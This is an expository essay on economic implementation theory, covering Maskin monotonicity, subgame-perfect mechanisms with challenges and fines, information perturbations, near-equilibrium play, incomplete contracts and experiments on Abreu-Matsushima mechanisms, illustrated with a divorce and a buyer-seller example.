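# Mechanisms with payments when information is slightly incomplete or play is only near equilibrium

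## The problem of implementation and its two assumptions

Implementation theory is a branch of economics, built on game theory, that studies how to reach a good collective decision when the person who sets the procedure does not know the facts the decision depends on. The participants usually know these facts, but they have their own interests and may not report honestly. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) describes the wider field as the "engineering" side of economic theory, in which the theorist starts from a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it.

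Echenique and Núñez (2024), in *Price & Choose*, illustrate the difficulty with a divorce. Ted and Joanna Kramer have to divide their assets and settle custody of their son Billy, and they ask a judge to arbitrate. The spouses know each other's preferences thoroughly, but the judge doesn't know either's. Ted earns well, so an award that one of them dislikes can include a payment. The judge wants a sensible compromise but has to rely on two people who might each gain by misleading the court.

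The *state* consists of the facts the spouses know and the judge does not, especially their preferences. A *social choice function*, or rule, assigns to each state the outcome the judge wants, including payments. The *mechanism* is the procedure the judge imposes. It specifies the moves open to each player and the outcome of each combination of moves. *Transfers* are the payments the mechanism requires, whether between the players or to a third party.

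Most results with transfers assume *quasi-linear utility*. If the decision is *a* and player *i* receives *t* (negative if she pays), her utility is *u<sub>i</sub>(a) + t*. A dollar is worth the same to her whatever the decision, and a decision is efficient if it maximizes the sum of the players' valuations *u<sub>i</sub>(a)*. Payments can divide the gains among the players in any proportion.

Asking people who know the state may not reveal it. In an example from Maskin, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants oil in one state and gas in the other, but only Alice and Bob know the state. Suppose it asks them both, follows their reports when they agree and tosses a coin when they don't. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports the gas state. Bob prefers oil in both, so he always reports the oil state, and the authority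 has to toss the coin every time.

Maskin then gives them a different game, with no reports in it. Alice picks a row of a small table and Bob, at the same moment, picks a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In the oil state, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice picks Top because she prefers oil to nuclear power in that state. In the gas state, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob picks Right because he prefers gas to nuclear power. The authority gets the fuel it wants in each state, even though it doesn't know which state has occurred.

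Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the standard distinction between partial and full implementation. *Partial implementation* requires that in every state some equilibrium produces the outcome the designer wants. *Full implementation* requires that the equilibrium outcomes be exactly the desired ones, which rules out bad equilibria.

*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) gives an example of how widely the two can differ. A planner asks three or more people to report the whole state and ignores a single dissenter. Since nobody can change the outcome alone, honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is a unanimous lie.

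*Virtual implementation* relaxes the target instead, requiring only that the desired outcome occur with probability close to one. This makes far more rules attainable. However, *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) points out that the designer must be ready to carry out, with some small probability, an outcome that everyone by then knows to be wasteful. The players would have every reason to renegotiate it.

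### Equilibrium and the empty threat

All these definitions depend on the concept of equilibrium. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. This standard is rather permissive in games with a sequence of moves, and a small invented game for the Kramers shows why.

Suppose that Joanna is to keep the family house, for which Ted has no use. The house is either sound, and worth 200 to her (in thousands of dollars), or damp, and worth 100. Both of them know which; the judge cannot find out. The judge's rule is that Joanna pays Ted half of what the house is worth to her: 100 if it is sound, 50 if it is damp. The mechanism has two steps. Ted asks for either 100 or 50. Joanna then takes the house at that price or refuses, and a refusal triggers a forced sale whose costs leave each of them with 10. The game tree has four branches:

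| Ted asks | Joanna | Ted gets | Joanna gets, house sound | Joanna gets, house damp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | takes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | refuses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | takes | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 50 | refuses | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the house is sound, and Joanna announces that she will refuse 100 and accept 50. Ted believes her and asks for 50. This is a Nash equilibrium because Ted would get only 10 by asking for more, and Joanna, who gets 150, cannot do better. But the outcome is wrong, because she should have paid 100, and it depends entirely on a plan that she never has to carry out. If Ted did ask for 100, refusing would cost her 90.

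In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, Mäler called such threats "empty" and credited Reinhard Selten with the concepts that exclude them. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* requires best responses at every point of the game, including points that the players never reach. We find it by working backwards. If the house is sound, Joanna would accept either price, so Ted asks for 100. If it is damp, she would accept only 50, so Ted asks for 50. Each state has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, which gives the outcome the judge wants. So if people play this way, the mechanism fully implements the half-price rule.

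### The two assumptions, relaxed

That success rests on two assumptions. The first is complete information, which means that the players know the state, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely. The second is exact play, which means that every player takes her best action at every point, even if it is only slightly better than the next best, and relies on everyone else to do the same.

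To relax the first, let the players observe signals of the state instead of the state itself. A *prior* is a probability distribution over states and signals together. Under a complete-information prior, call it μ, any combination in which some player's signal differs from the true state has probability zero. An *information perturbation* replaces μ with a nearby prior, under which each player receives a very accurate but imperfect signal. To study arbitrarily small doubts, Aghion and colleagues take a sequence of priors ν<sub>1</sub>, ν<sub>2</sub>, … that converges to μ, in the sense that

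max |ν<sub>k</sub>(θ, s) − μ(θ, s)| → 0,

where θ is the state, *s* is the list of signals and the maximum runs over all combinations of the two.

These doubts are small. Far enough along the sequence, and for any signals that could occur under μ, everybody assigns some state a probability close to one, everybody is nearly sure that everybody does, and so on. Aghion and colleagues also leave the players' payoffs unchanged. Earlier work on the fragility of equilibrium allowed a few "crazy types", such as players who enjoy telling the truth for its own sake, so a failure that needs no such types is harder to dismiss. But a result of this kind needs only one damaging sequence of priors, so it does not show that every small doubt does damage. Under a milder kind of doubt, the *private-value perturbation*, each player is certain of her own preferences and unsure only about the others'.

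With imperfect signals, backward reasoning is no longer enough, because a player's best move depends on what she infers from the moves she has seen. The usual tool is *sequential equilibrium*, which specifies beliefs along with strategies. Each player's strategy must be optimal at every point given her beliefs there. The beliefs must also be the limit of those given by Bayes' rule when players make every possible move with positive probability, as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. This leaves a good deal of freedom in what a player believes after an unexpected move, since her beliefs depend on who she thinks was most likely to make a mistake.

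Relaxing the second assumption means allowing a player to choose an *epsilon-maximizer*, an action whose payoff is within a small amount ε of the best available. A player may have several, so the theory also needs a rule for which one she chooses. In Echenique and Núñez's mechanism, one player puts prices on the options and the other chooses. They assume *adversarial selection*, in which the second player picks the epsilon-maximizer that leaves the first player with the least. The first player expects this and comes within ε of the best he can secure against it. Echenique and Núñez motivate the assumption by negative reciprocity, the readiness to harm someone else even at some loss to oneself.

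Novikov describes other choices, from a Russian tradition of control theory. Its default is the "benevolence hypothesis", under which an indifferent agent does what suits the designer best. The cautious alternative is to evaluate a mechanism at the solution worst for the designer. Adversarial selection is pessimistic in a narrower sense, since the harm falls on the other player, and harming Ted need not upset the judge's plan.

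### Two ways for a result to fail

Aghion and colleagues split full implementation into two requirements: an equilibrium with the desired outcome exists, and no equilibrium has any other outcome. If the first fails, even partial implementation is lost. If only the second fails, partial implementation survives, but the designer has to hope that the players settle on the right equilibrium. The house example illustrates both failures, using signal patterns modelled on those that Aghion and colleagues use for a buyer and a seller.

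Suppose first that Ted and Joanna each have a nearly perfect signal of the state of the house, and that Ted's is much more accurate. If Ted asked for 100 exactly when his signal was "sound", Joanna would treat that request as proof of his signal and pay even if her own signal was "damp". But then Ted would also ask for 100 when his signal was "damp". The honest equilibrium therefore disappears, however close to perfect the signals are.

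Even without truthful play, this small game can still produce the right outcome almost always. It has an equilibrium in which Ted bluffs very rarely and Joanna sometimes calls the bluff when her own signal is "damp". Aghion and colleagues note that their results on truth-telling do not exclude mixed equilibria of this kind.

With a different pattern of errors, the house is almost certainly damp when the two signals conflict. There is then a sequential equilibrium, at every small level of doubt, in which Ted asks for 50 and Joanna plans to refuse 100, whatever signals they have seen. Her threat to refuse was empty under complete information. Now, if Ted unexpectedly asks for 100, Joanna may conclude that he saw a "damp" signal and asked by mistake, in which case the house is worth only 100 to her and refusing is right. Ted foresees the refusal and keeps to 50, so Joanna pays 50 even for a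 sound house. The honest equilibrium also still exists.

The half-price rule is exposed in this way because it violates Maskin monotonicity, which requires an outcome to stay chosen when no player has come to rank it lower. The kind of doubt also matters, because under a private-value perturbation Joanna would know for certain what the house was worth to her, so no request from Ted could change her mind and her threat would remain empty.

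The effect of near-best play depends on a player's *margin*, which is what she loses by taking her second-best action instead of her best one. The smallest margin in the two-price game is 10 (Joanna's, when Ted asks 100 for a damp house), so the mechanism works exactly as before for any ε below 10. If Ted could name any price, he would ask 190 for a sound house, and Joanna's margin would be zero because she gets 10 whether she takes the house or refuses it. Exact equilibrium still requires her to take it. Under adversarial selection she refuses unless the price is more than ε below 190, so Ted has to lower his price by slightly more than ε. The equilibrium at 190 disappears, but the one that replaces it still gives Joanna the house at nearly the same price.

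## 1977 to 1999: what payments achieve under full information and exact play

A designer who cannot rely on players to see through empty threats has to make sure that every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome. Maskin worked out which rules allow this in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which had circulated as a working paper since 1977. By the time it was published, other economists had used payments and a sequence of moves to get around the result's main restriction.

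### Maskin's theorem

Take an outcome *a* and a player *i*. Her *lower contour set* in state θ, written *L<sub>i</sub>(a, θ)*, contains every outcome that she likes no better than *a* in that state. If the state changes to θ′ and she still likes none of those outcomes better than *a*, then *a* has not fallen in her ranking. A social choice function *f* is *Maskin monotonic* if, for every pair of states θ and θ′,

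*f(θ) = a* and *L<sub>i</sub>(a, θ) ⊆ L<sub>i</sub>(a, θ′)* for every player *i* together imply *f(θ′) = a*.

A mechanism can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule has this property. Suppose that a mechanism implements *f*, and that *f(θ) = a*. Then the players have equilibrium moves in state θ that lead to *a*. Since nobody gains by deviating, every outcome that player *i* could bring about by changing only her own move lies in *L<sub>i</sub>(a, θ)*. If *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking in θ′, those outcomes also lie in *L<sub>i</sub>(a, θ′)*, so the same moves are an equilibrium in θ′ and still lead to *a*. Because the mechanism implements *f*, *f(θ′)* must be *a*.

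With three or more players, monotonicity is almost sufficient as well. Maskin adds one condition, *no veto power*, which requires the rule to choose any outcome that all players, or all but one, rank first. As Maskin and Sjostrom note, this condition is usually satisfied automatically when players divide money or goods, because each player most prefers to have everything and so no two share a favourite outcome.

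In the mechanism behind this half of the theorem, each player announces a state, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to *n*, the number of players. If everybody announces the same state and the outcome the rule assigns to it, that outcome happens. If exactly one player dissents, she gets the outcome she asks for, but only if she would like it no better than the others' outcome in the state they announced. In every other case, the numbers select one player, and the outcome she announced happens.

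Suppose that everybody announces the same false state, and that this leads to the wrong outcome. By monotonicity, the wrong outcome must rank lower for somebody in the true state than in the announced one. That player can ask for and get something she prefers in the true state but would not have preferred in the announced one. The unanimous lie is therefore no longer an equilibrium, as it was when the planner ignored a lone dissenter. Unanimous truth-telling is still an equilibrium, because a dissenter can then get only what she likes no better. When announcements conflict, at least *n* − 1 players could each change their number and take their own favourite outcome, so there is no equilibrium unless they already have it. Maskin's working paper lacked a complete proof of this half of the result. Williams, Repullo and Saijo supplied rigorous proofs between 1986 and 1988.

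### A rule that fails the test

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, point out that monotonicity becomes restrictive when a rule settles who pays for a project as well as whether to build it. For the building decision alone, the requirement seems harmless, since if a town would build a bridge, it should still build it when residents come to like it more. Suppose, however, that the rule also sets contributions, that every household values the bridge at 1 in one state, and that in another state the first household values it at 100. The bridge is worth building in both states. The original package of bridge and contributions has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so a monotonic rule has to keep the contributions as they were. Monotonicity therefore rules out any rule that charges people more when they benefit more.

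Aghion and colleagues use a smaller example from Hart and Moore. A seller has one item to sell to a buyer, who values it at 14 if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both of them know the quality, but no court can determine it. The seller has no production cost and cares only about the money she receives. Under the desired rule, the buyer always gets the item and pays exactly what it is worth to him.

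This rule is not monotonic. In the low state, the buyer pays 10 and has a payoff of zero. Any other arrangement gives him the item with probability *q* and charges him *p*. He likes it no better than buying at 10 if 10*q* − *p* ≤ 0, which means that *p* is at least 10*q*. In the high state, such an arrangement gives him at most 14*q* − 10*q* = 4*q*, while buying at 10 gives him 4. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, he still likes it no better than buying at 10. The seller's ranking is the same in both states. A monotonic rule would therefore keep the price at 10, but the desired rule raises it to 14.

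So no one-shot mechanism implements this rule in Nash equilibrium. Any moves that lead to a sale at 10 when quality is low are also an equilibrium when quality is high, and the buyer then pays 10 for an item worth 14 to him. The argument requires that the seller have no use for the item. If she also valued it at 14 in the high state, selling at 10 would rank lower for her than in the low state, and the argument would fail.

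### Announcement, challenge and test

Moore and Repullo's solution was to let the players move in turn and require subgame perfection. Aghion and colleagues give the following mechanism for the buyer and seller.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he buys the item for 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can accept a price of 10, which also ends the game, or challenge him.
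3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then have the item for 6. If he takes it, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine. If he refuses, she has to pay the third party 9 herself, and a fair lottery decides which of the two gets the item.

These are the payoffs, with the seller's counted in money alone:

| Course of play | Buyer, quality high | Buyer, quality low | Seller |
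|---|---|---|---|
| "High", buys at 14 | 0 | −4 | 14 |
| "Low", no challenge, buys at 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buys at 6 | −1 | −5 | 15 |
| "Low", challenge, refuses | −2 | −4 | −9 |

Suppose that quality is high. In the last stage, a challenged buyer takes the item at 6, because that gives him −1 instead of −2. The seller foresees this and challenges a "low" announcement, since that brings her 15 instead of 10. The buyer therefore expects −1 from lying and 0 from honesty, so he announces "high".

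When quality is low, a challenged buyer refuses, because refusing leaves him with −4 rather than −5. A challenge would therefore cost the seller 9, so she accepts the 10. (Aghion and colleagues put her loss at 4, because they credit her with half of the item's value when she has an even chance of keeping it, but her choice is the same.) The buyer announces "low" and gets 0, whereas announcing "high" would have cost him 4. Each state has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the buyer tells the truth and pays what the item is worth.

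Maskin's theorem implies that the mechanism still has a bad Nash equilibrium. In it, when quality is high, the buyer announces "low" and threatens to refuse the item at 6, and the seller believes him and does not challenge. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because carrying out the threat would leave the buyer 1 worse off.

Getting the item for certain, instead of a half chance of it, is worth 7 to the buyer if quality is high and 5 if it is low. The buyer will therefore accept an offer price between 5 and 7 only if quality is high, and a price of 6 leaves the same margin in both cases. The fine must exceed 8 because a buyer who lies about a high-quality item and then takes it at 6 ends up with 8 minus the fine.

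That last margin is only 1, though, and a larger fine would not widen it, because the buyer has already paid the fine by then. If he is willing to give up 1 to hurt the seller, he refuses the offer and leaves her with −9. A seller who expects this will not challenge, so the lie succeeds. The mechanism also depends on the seller being sure of what a challenged buyer will do, and Aghion and colleagues later showed that arbitrarily small errors in the two players' signals can eliminate its honest equilibrium.

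### The general form with money

Moore and Repullo's general version for two players with quasi-linear utility works in the same way. Let θ<sub>1</sub> stand for the first player's preferences, so that her utility from decision *d* and payment *t* is *u*<sub>1</sub>(*d*, θ<sub>1</sub>) − *t*. She announces θ<sub>1</sub>. The second player either agrees or challenges by announcing some other preferences φ<sub>1</sub>. After a challenge, the first player has to choose between two options, decision *x* with payment *t<sub>x</sub>* and decision *y* with payment *t<sub>y</sub>*, which the mechanism selects so that

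*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, θ<sub>1</sub>) − *t<sub>x</sub>* > *u*<sub>1</sub>(*y*, θ<sub>1</sub>) − *t<sub>y</sub>*,

*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, φ<sub>1</sub>) − *t<sub>x</sub>* < *u*<sub>1</sub>(*y*, φ<sub>1</sub>) − *t<sub>y</sub>*.

This is a *test pair*, from which she picks *x* if her announcement was true and *y* if the challenger is right. In the buyer-seller example, *x* was the lottery at no charge and *y* was the item at 6.

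She pays a large fine Δ in either case. If she picks *y*, the challenger receives the fine. If she picks *x*, the challenger also pays Δ and the planner collects 2Δ. The players then repeat the procedure with their roles reversed to establish the second player's preferences. If nobody challenges, the planner carries out the decision and payments that the rule assigns to the two announcements.

Payments make this mechanism widely applicable. If two sets of preferences differ, moving from some decision to another is worth more under the first set than under the second, and any price between those two values yields a test pair. If utilities are bounded, the designer can also make Δ large enough to outweigh any gain from lying. The liar's fine goes to the challenger, so the one player who can expose the lie has an incentive to do so.

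Moore and Repullo's mechanism avoids Maskin's restriction because the test pair need not include the outcome that the rule selects. In a one-shot mechanism, that outcome remains an equilibrium when the state changes unless somebody then ranks it lower. Moore and Repullo's mechanism needs only a pair of available outcomes that some player ranks one way in one state and the opposite way in the other. The buyer had no such reversal around a sale at 10, but did have one between the lottery and the item at 6.

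Moore and Repullo conclude that a mechanism of this kind can implement any public decision with any division of the payments. If there are more than two players, it is even enough that one other person knows each player's preferences, since that person can do the challenging. A third player can then receive the 2Δ, so that no money leaves the group even after a false challenge. (The older payment schemes of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves make honesty best whatever others do, but their payments do not in general sum to zero.)

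Moore and Repullo also prove a theorem that doesn't require money, only at least one divisible private good that everybody wants more of. They call such settings economic environments. With three or more players, a mechanism of at most three stages can implement any social choice function there. With two players, it must also be possible to waste enough of the good to leave both worse off, because when two people contradict each other, the designer can't tell who is accusing whom of lying.

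The mechanisms in these wider proofs are much less plausible as real institutions. All players move simultaneously at every stage. At the start, each player announces a state, an outcome and an integer, and if the announcements conflict badly enough, whoever named the highest integer chooses the outcome. Such a conflict can't occur in equilibrium because some player would always want to name a higher integer. Moore and Repullo call these mechanisms "far from simple" and the players' options "unconvincingly rich", and say the mechanisms are meant "to demonstrate what is possible, not what is realistic".

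Moore and Repullo defend the simpler version by arguing that people who move one at a time will probably find the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their confidence in this backward reasoning was a judgement about how people think, and they had no experiments to support it. They preferred their approach to a then-new one by Palfrey and Srivastava, which implemented an even wider class of rules without stages by assuming that nobody uses a *weakly dominated* move, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Moore and Repullo doubted that players would always avoid such moves, particularly if an equilibrium containing them was better for everyone. In 1992 Abreu and Matsushima added a one-shot mechanism for virtual implementation.

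### What this meant for contracts

These results especially interested economists who study contracts. Two firms may both observe a fact, such as the quality of a component, that neither can prove in court. Economists call such a fact *observable* but not *verifiable*. A contract cannot refer to it directly, but can commit the firms to a mechanism whose moves a court can see.

In one application, Moore and Repullo consider two business partners who want to insure each other. Only the partners know how much each has earned, and their interests over any sure payment between them are directly opposed, so no one-shot mechanism can make the payment depend on their earnings. But Moore and Repullo assume that people become more willing to take risks as they grow richer, so a partner's choice between two gambles reveals how rich he is, and the gambles can serve as the test pair.

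This threatened an influential theory of why firms own things, which Grossman and Hart proposed in 1986 and Hart and Moore developed in 1990. *Two Remarks on the Property-Rights Literature* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) sets out a typical version. A buyer and a seller plan to trade a good that they cannot yet describe and that requires a particular machine. Before they trade, the seller can spend money to lower her costs, and the buyer to get more out of the good. No court can verify the spending or its results, so the two bargain over the price afterwards and split the gains equally.

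If the buyer and seller own the machine jointly, neither can use it elsewhere without the other's consent. Each keeps only half the value that his or her investment adds, so both invest too little. If the buyer owns the machine, he can threaten to take it to another seller. This lets him keep all the value his investment adds, while the seller still keeps half of hers. In this theory, ownership matters because it is the only thing the contract can settle in advance.

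*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argued that rational parties could settle much more. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives the simplest version. A producer spends *e*<sub>1</sub> on research, which raises the value *v* of her product to a buyer. The buyer spends *e*<sub>2</sub> on developing an input, which lowers the cost *c* of making the product. Once both know *v* and *c*, the buyer announces *v*, the producer announces *c*, and each may challenge the other's announcement.

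If the buyer says 10 when the truth is 14, for instance, the producer can make him choose between buying at 12 and not trading. Only a buyer who has lied would buy. A challenged player pays the challenger a fine *f*, and a challenger who turns out to be wrong must then pay out 2*f*. With fines large enough to keep both of them honest, the contract sets the price at *v* + *c* + *k*, where *k* is a constant that they agreed at the start. The two payoffs are then

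producer: (*v* + *c* + *k*) − *c* − *e*<sub>1</sub> = *v* + *k* − *e*<sub>1</sub>,

buyer: *v* − (*v* + *c* + *k*) − *e*<sub>2</sub> = −*c* − *k* − *e*<sub>2</sub>.

The producer gets the full benefit of her research, and the buyer bears the full production cost that his spending can reduce. Both therefore invest the efficient amount, no matter who owns the machine.

That deals with facts that a court cannot verify, but defenders of incomplete contracts also argued that contracts are incomplete because nobody can describe in advance all the goods the parties may eventually want to trade. Maskin and Tirole's main contribution was to reply that people who invest sensibly must already have some idea of their possible payoffs and how likely each is. The parties can therefore write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later, with challenges to deter false descriptions.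 Under certain conditions, this gives them the same welfare as a contract that described everything from the start, a result known as the irrelevance theorem.

The conditions exclude some cases, because challenges reveal only what people have preferences about. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose product comes out blue if he worked and red if he shirked, although nobody cares about the colour. The parties could have agreed to pay him for a blue product and insured him against everything else if they had foreseen this. If they did not, no later test can reveal the colour, and he has to bear some risk. But Maskin and Tirole say that virtually none of the models they were criticising has this feature.

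Renegotiation is a more serious difficulty. A false challenge has to cost the challenger money, and that money goes to a third party because the person challenged would otherwise have a reason to make true challenges fail. But Maskin points out that the buyer and seller would rather split the money than give it away. In the 14/10 example, suppose that quality is high, the buyer has lied and the seller has challenged. If the buyer refuses the item at 6, the seller owes the third party 9. If they agree to split that 9 equally instead, the buyer ends up with −2 + 4.5 = 2.5, which is better than the −1 he gets by accepting. The seller ends up with −4.5, but she would have had 10 if she had not challenged, so she does not challenge.

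Segal, and Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), built models in which the parties might turn out to want any of a great many goods. With enough possible goods, renegotiation makes even the best mechanism no better for the parties than having no contract. Hart and Moore presented their model as the rigorous foundation that the theory had lacked.

Maskin and Tirole replied that rational parties could prevent renegotiation if they wanted to, for example with a clause that lets either of them collect a large penalty by revealing a second, secret contract. They also pointed out that people in these models are indifferent to risk. If the challenger dislikes risk, the contract can replace her fine with a gamble that gives her an equal chance of paying the other party a large sum or receiving the same sum from him. The gamble punishes her severely but gives him nothing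 on average, so he has no reason to make a true challenge fail. The two would still want to renegotiate the gamble after a false challenge, but if the stakes are high enough she does badly even then.

The second reply shows that the negative results depend on attitudes to risk, but it is less convincing as a description of contracts that anyone would sign, because the proof needs gambles with no upper limit. Maskin himself says that his mechanism does not resemble those in use.

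Maskin and Tirole's paper on property rights also considers a contract closer to ordinary business practice. The parties own the machine jointly, and one of them, chosen at random, gets the right to sell his or her share to the other at a price fixed in advance. The contract sets the price so that selling is profitable only if the other party has invested too little, in which case the other party must also pay a tax to the public. A large enough tax makes both invest efficiently, even if they can later agree between themselves to avoid it. Without payments to outsiders, and with renegotiation allowed, a contract that treats both parties equally can let each keep at most 75 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 50 cents under plain joint ownership.

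Tirole (1999), in a survey of the dispute, attributes the trouble to a tension between two assumptions of the incomplete-contracts literature, that the parties are rational and that transaction costs stop them from writing better contracts. Maskin suspected that a better explanation would have to start from the limits of people's ability to foresee their payoffs, but in 2002 he knew of no useful model of these limits. Maskin and Tirole followed their opponents in assuming that both parties know the state exactly by the time they play the mechanism or bargain.

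## 1992 to 2002: the first doubts about exact play

Maskin's mechanism settles conflicting reports with a contest in whole numbers, and Moore and Repullo's works only if players reason backwards through a sequence of moves. Abreu and Matsushima (1992) avoided both in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*. They showed that, with three or more players and very weak restrictions on preferences, a one-shot mechanism with finitely many moves can virtually implement any social choice function. The result also holds when players randomize, which some earlier work had arbitrarily ruled out.

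Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism relies on *strict dominance*. A move is strictly dominated if some other move leaves the player better off whatever the others do, so a rational player never makes it. If everyone knows this, we can delete all such moves, then delete any moves that are dominated in the smaller game, and repeat until no dominated moves are left. Only truthful reports remain. Critics soon asked whether real people would follow the reasoning that far.

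### Ten reports and a small fine

In a simplified version of the mechanism for the Kramers' house, a lodger also knows whether the house is sound. As before, the house is worth 200 to Joanna if sound and 100 if damp (in thousands of dollars), and the judge wants her to pay Ted 100 or 50 respectively. Ted, Joanna and the lodger write their answers separately and hand them in at the same time.

1. Joanna writes whether she would buy the house for 150. With a probability of 1 in 100, the judge acts on this answer, so that she either buys at 150 or goes without, and the ordinary price no longer matters.
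2. The lodger writes whether the house is sound. If he contradicts Joanna's answer, he pays 20.
3. All three then write "sound" or "damp" ten more times. The price consists of ten equal pieces. The majority of the first reports sets the first piece at 10 or 5, the majority of the second reports sets the second piece, and so on.
4. Whoever is earliest to depart from the lodger's statement pays a fine of 6. If several people depart at the same point, each of them pays. Every departure also costs a token amount, which comes to a dollar at most over all ten reports.

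The court keeps the fines. If the house is sound, Joanna accepts the offer of 150, because refusing would give up a 1-in-100 chance of gaining 50 and her answer has no other effect on her. The lodger can work this out, and he tells the truth because a lie would cost him 20 and could save him little more than 6.

Joanna wants a low price, but lying in the first of the ten reports lowers it only if exactly one of the others lies too. She would then save 5 and pay the fine of 6. If both of the others lie, the piece is cheap without her help, and telling the truth saves her the fine. If neither lies, they outvote her, and the lie costs her at least the token charge. She therefore does better with a true first report in every case, and so do Ted and the lodger.

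Once all three can count on true first reports, the earliest anyone could lie is in the second report, and the same calculation rules that out. Repeating the argument ten times leaves only the truth. Joanna then has a 99% chance of getting the house for 100, which is the outcome the judge wanted.

### The fine and the number of reports

The fine only has to exceed the value of one piece. If each player makes *K* reports, a piece is worth $50,000/*K*, so the judge can use as small a fine as he likes by asking for more reports. The price of a smaller fine is a longer argument:

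| Reports per player | Fine must exceed | Rounds of elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 3 |
| 10 | $5,000 | 12 |
| 100 | $500 | 102 |
| 1,000 | $50 | 1,002 |

Suppose there are 1,000 reports and the fine is $60. The house is sound and the lodger has truthfully said so, but all three people write "damp" 1,000 times, which costs each of them $61. If only one of them switched to the truth, she would save the $61 but change nothing else, because the other two would still outvote her on every piece. If all three ignore losses below $100, nobody has a reason to switch, and Ted receives $50,000 too little. The elimination stops at the first report, and every later step depends on that one.

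The judge can prevent this with a larger fine. The earliest liar can always escape the fine by giving up at most one piece, so no lie survives in equilibrium if the fine exceeds the value of a piece by more than ε. But Joanna's answer about buying at 150 raises the same problem. She has only $500 at stake (a 1-in-100 chance of gaining or losing $50,000). If she ignores losses up to ε, the judge must act on her answer with a probability greater than ε/50,000. Near-best play therefore sets a lower limit on both the fine and how often the judge must accept an outcome he does not want.

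Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, removed the unwanted outcome altogether. With three or more players and arbitrarily small fines, they implemented any social choice function exactly, again with a finite mechanism. But players now have to discard weakly dominated moves, and Moore and Repullo had already doubted that people would reliably do so. Such a move loses nothing against some behaviour by the others, so a player who ignores small losses has even less reason to avoid it.

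### Would anyone follow the argument to the end?

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, objected to predictions that need many rounds of elimination, each with little money at stake. In their example, two players each choose red or blue. If both choose red, each gets twice as much as if both choose blue, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Almost everyone would expect two reds. But a planner who wants two blues can split the game into many pieces, ask each player for a sequence of choices, and fine whoever chooses red earliest in the sequence. Iterated elimination then leaves only all-blue sequences. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that real players would abandon this reasoning and both choose red.

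In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) argued that conventional decision theory accepts this logic. The known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality arise when a player sees a move that no rational opponent would have made and has to make sense of it. This can't happen in a one-shot mechanism, because players don't see each other's moves until it is over. They also suggested that a planner could explain the mechanism to the players or raise the fine.

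However, Sefton and Yavaş (1996) point out in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* that an explanation helps only if each player believes the others are persuaded too, and that it is hard to persuade two people to follow an argument that leaves both of them poorer. By this stage, both sides were guessing how people would behave. Glazer and Rosenthal "would hesitate to give long odds" on success, while Abreu and Matsushima had a "gut instinct" that the mechanism would do reasonably well.

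Sefton and Yavaş tested the red and blue game on 90 people at Pennsylvania State University in 1993. All-red paid 480 points in total, all-blue paid 240, and the fine was 90. One group of 30 played the game in 4 pieces, one in 8 and one in 12. After a practice round, everyone played 14 times for money, against a new opponent each time.

If both players plan to switch to red at the same piece, either has an incentive to wait one piece longer. She would avoid the fine of 90 and lose only the payment for one red match.

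| Pieces | Payment for one red match | Net gain from waiting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | −30 | many equilibria |
| 8 | 60 | 30 | all blue |
| 12 | 40 | 50 | all blue |

The results were almost the reverse of the prediction. With 8 or 12 pieces, only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue in the last seven rounds. With 4 pieces, where there are many equilibria in theory, 29 of the 30 sequences in the last round were entirely blue, even though two players who chose red throughout would each have earned 390 after the fine instead of 240.

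Nearly everyone began with blue and switched to red once. In all three groups they chose blue about three or four times before switching, so adding pieces reduced the share of blue. Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people follow the argument for only about four steps.

Small stakes alone do not seem to explain this, although 100 points were worth only 25 cents. Waiting one piece longer was worth 7.5 cents with 8 pieces and 12.5 cents with 12, so people who simply ignored losses below some fixed amount should have held out longer in the game with 12. The number of blue choices hardly differed, which suggests that the length of the argument matters in its own right. Stopping early was also profitable for the pair. With 8 pieces, two players who both switched after four blues earned 270 points each, 30 more than if they had followed the theory.

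This was a severe test, since the planner was working against the players' common interest. Sefton and Yavaş therefore ran a second experiment with 90 more people, in which both players did better with two blues but blue was the riskier choice. This time, having more pieces helped in one comparison, between 8 and 12. By the last round, nobody in the 8-piece group chose blue throughout, while over all rounds 38% of the sequences in the 12-piece group were entirely blue. The 4-piece group still did slightly better, at 43%.

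### The sequential version

Perhaps the trouble was that players had to work out the order of elimination for themselves. In 1996 Glazer and Perry proposed a version in which players take turns and see each other's choices, and whoever is *last* to make the unwanted choice pays the fine. They expected people to find this more intuitive.

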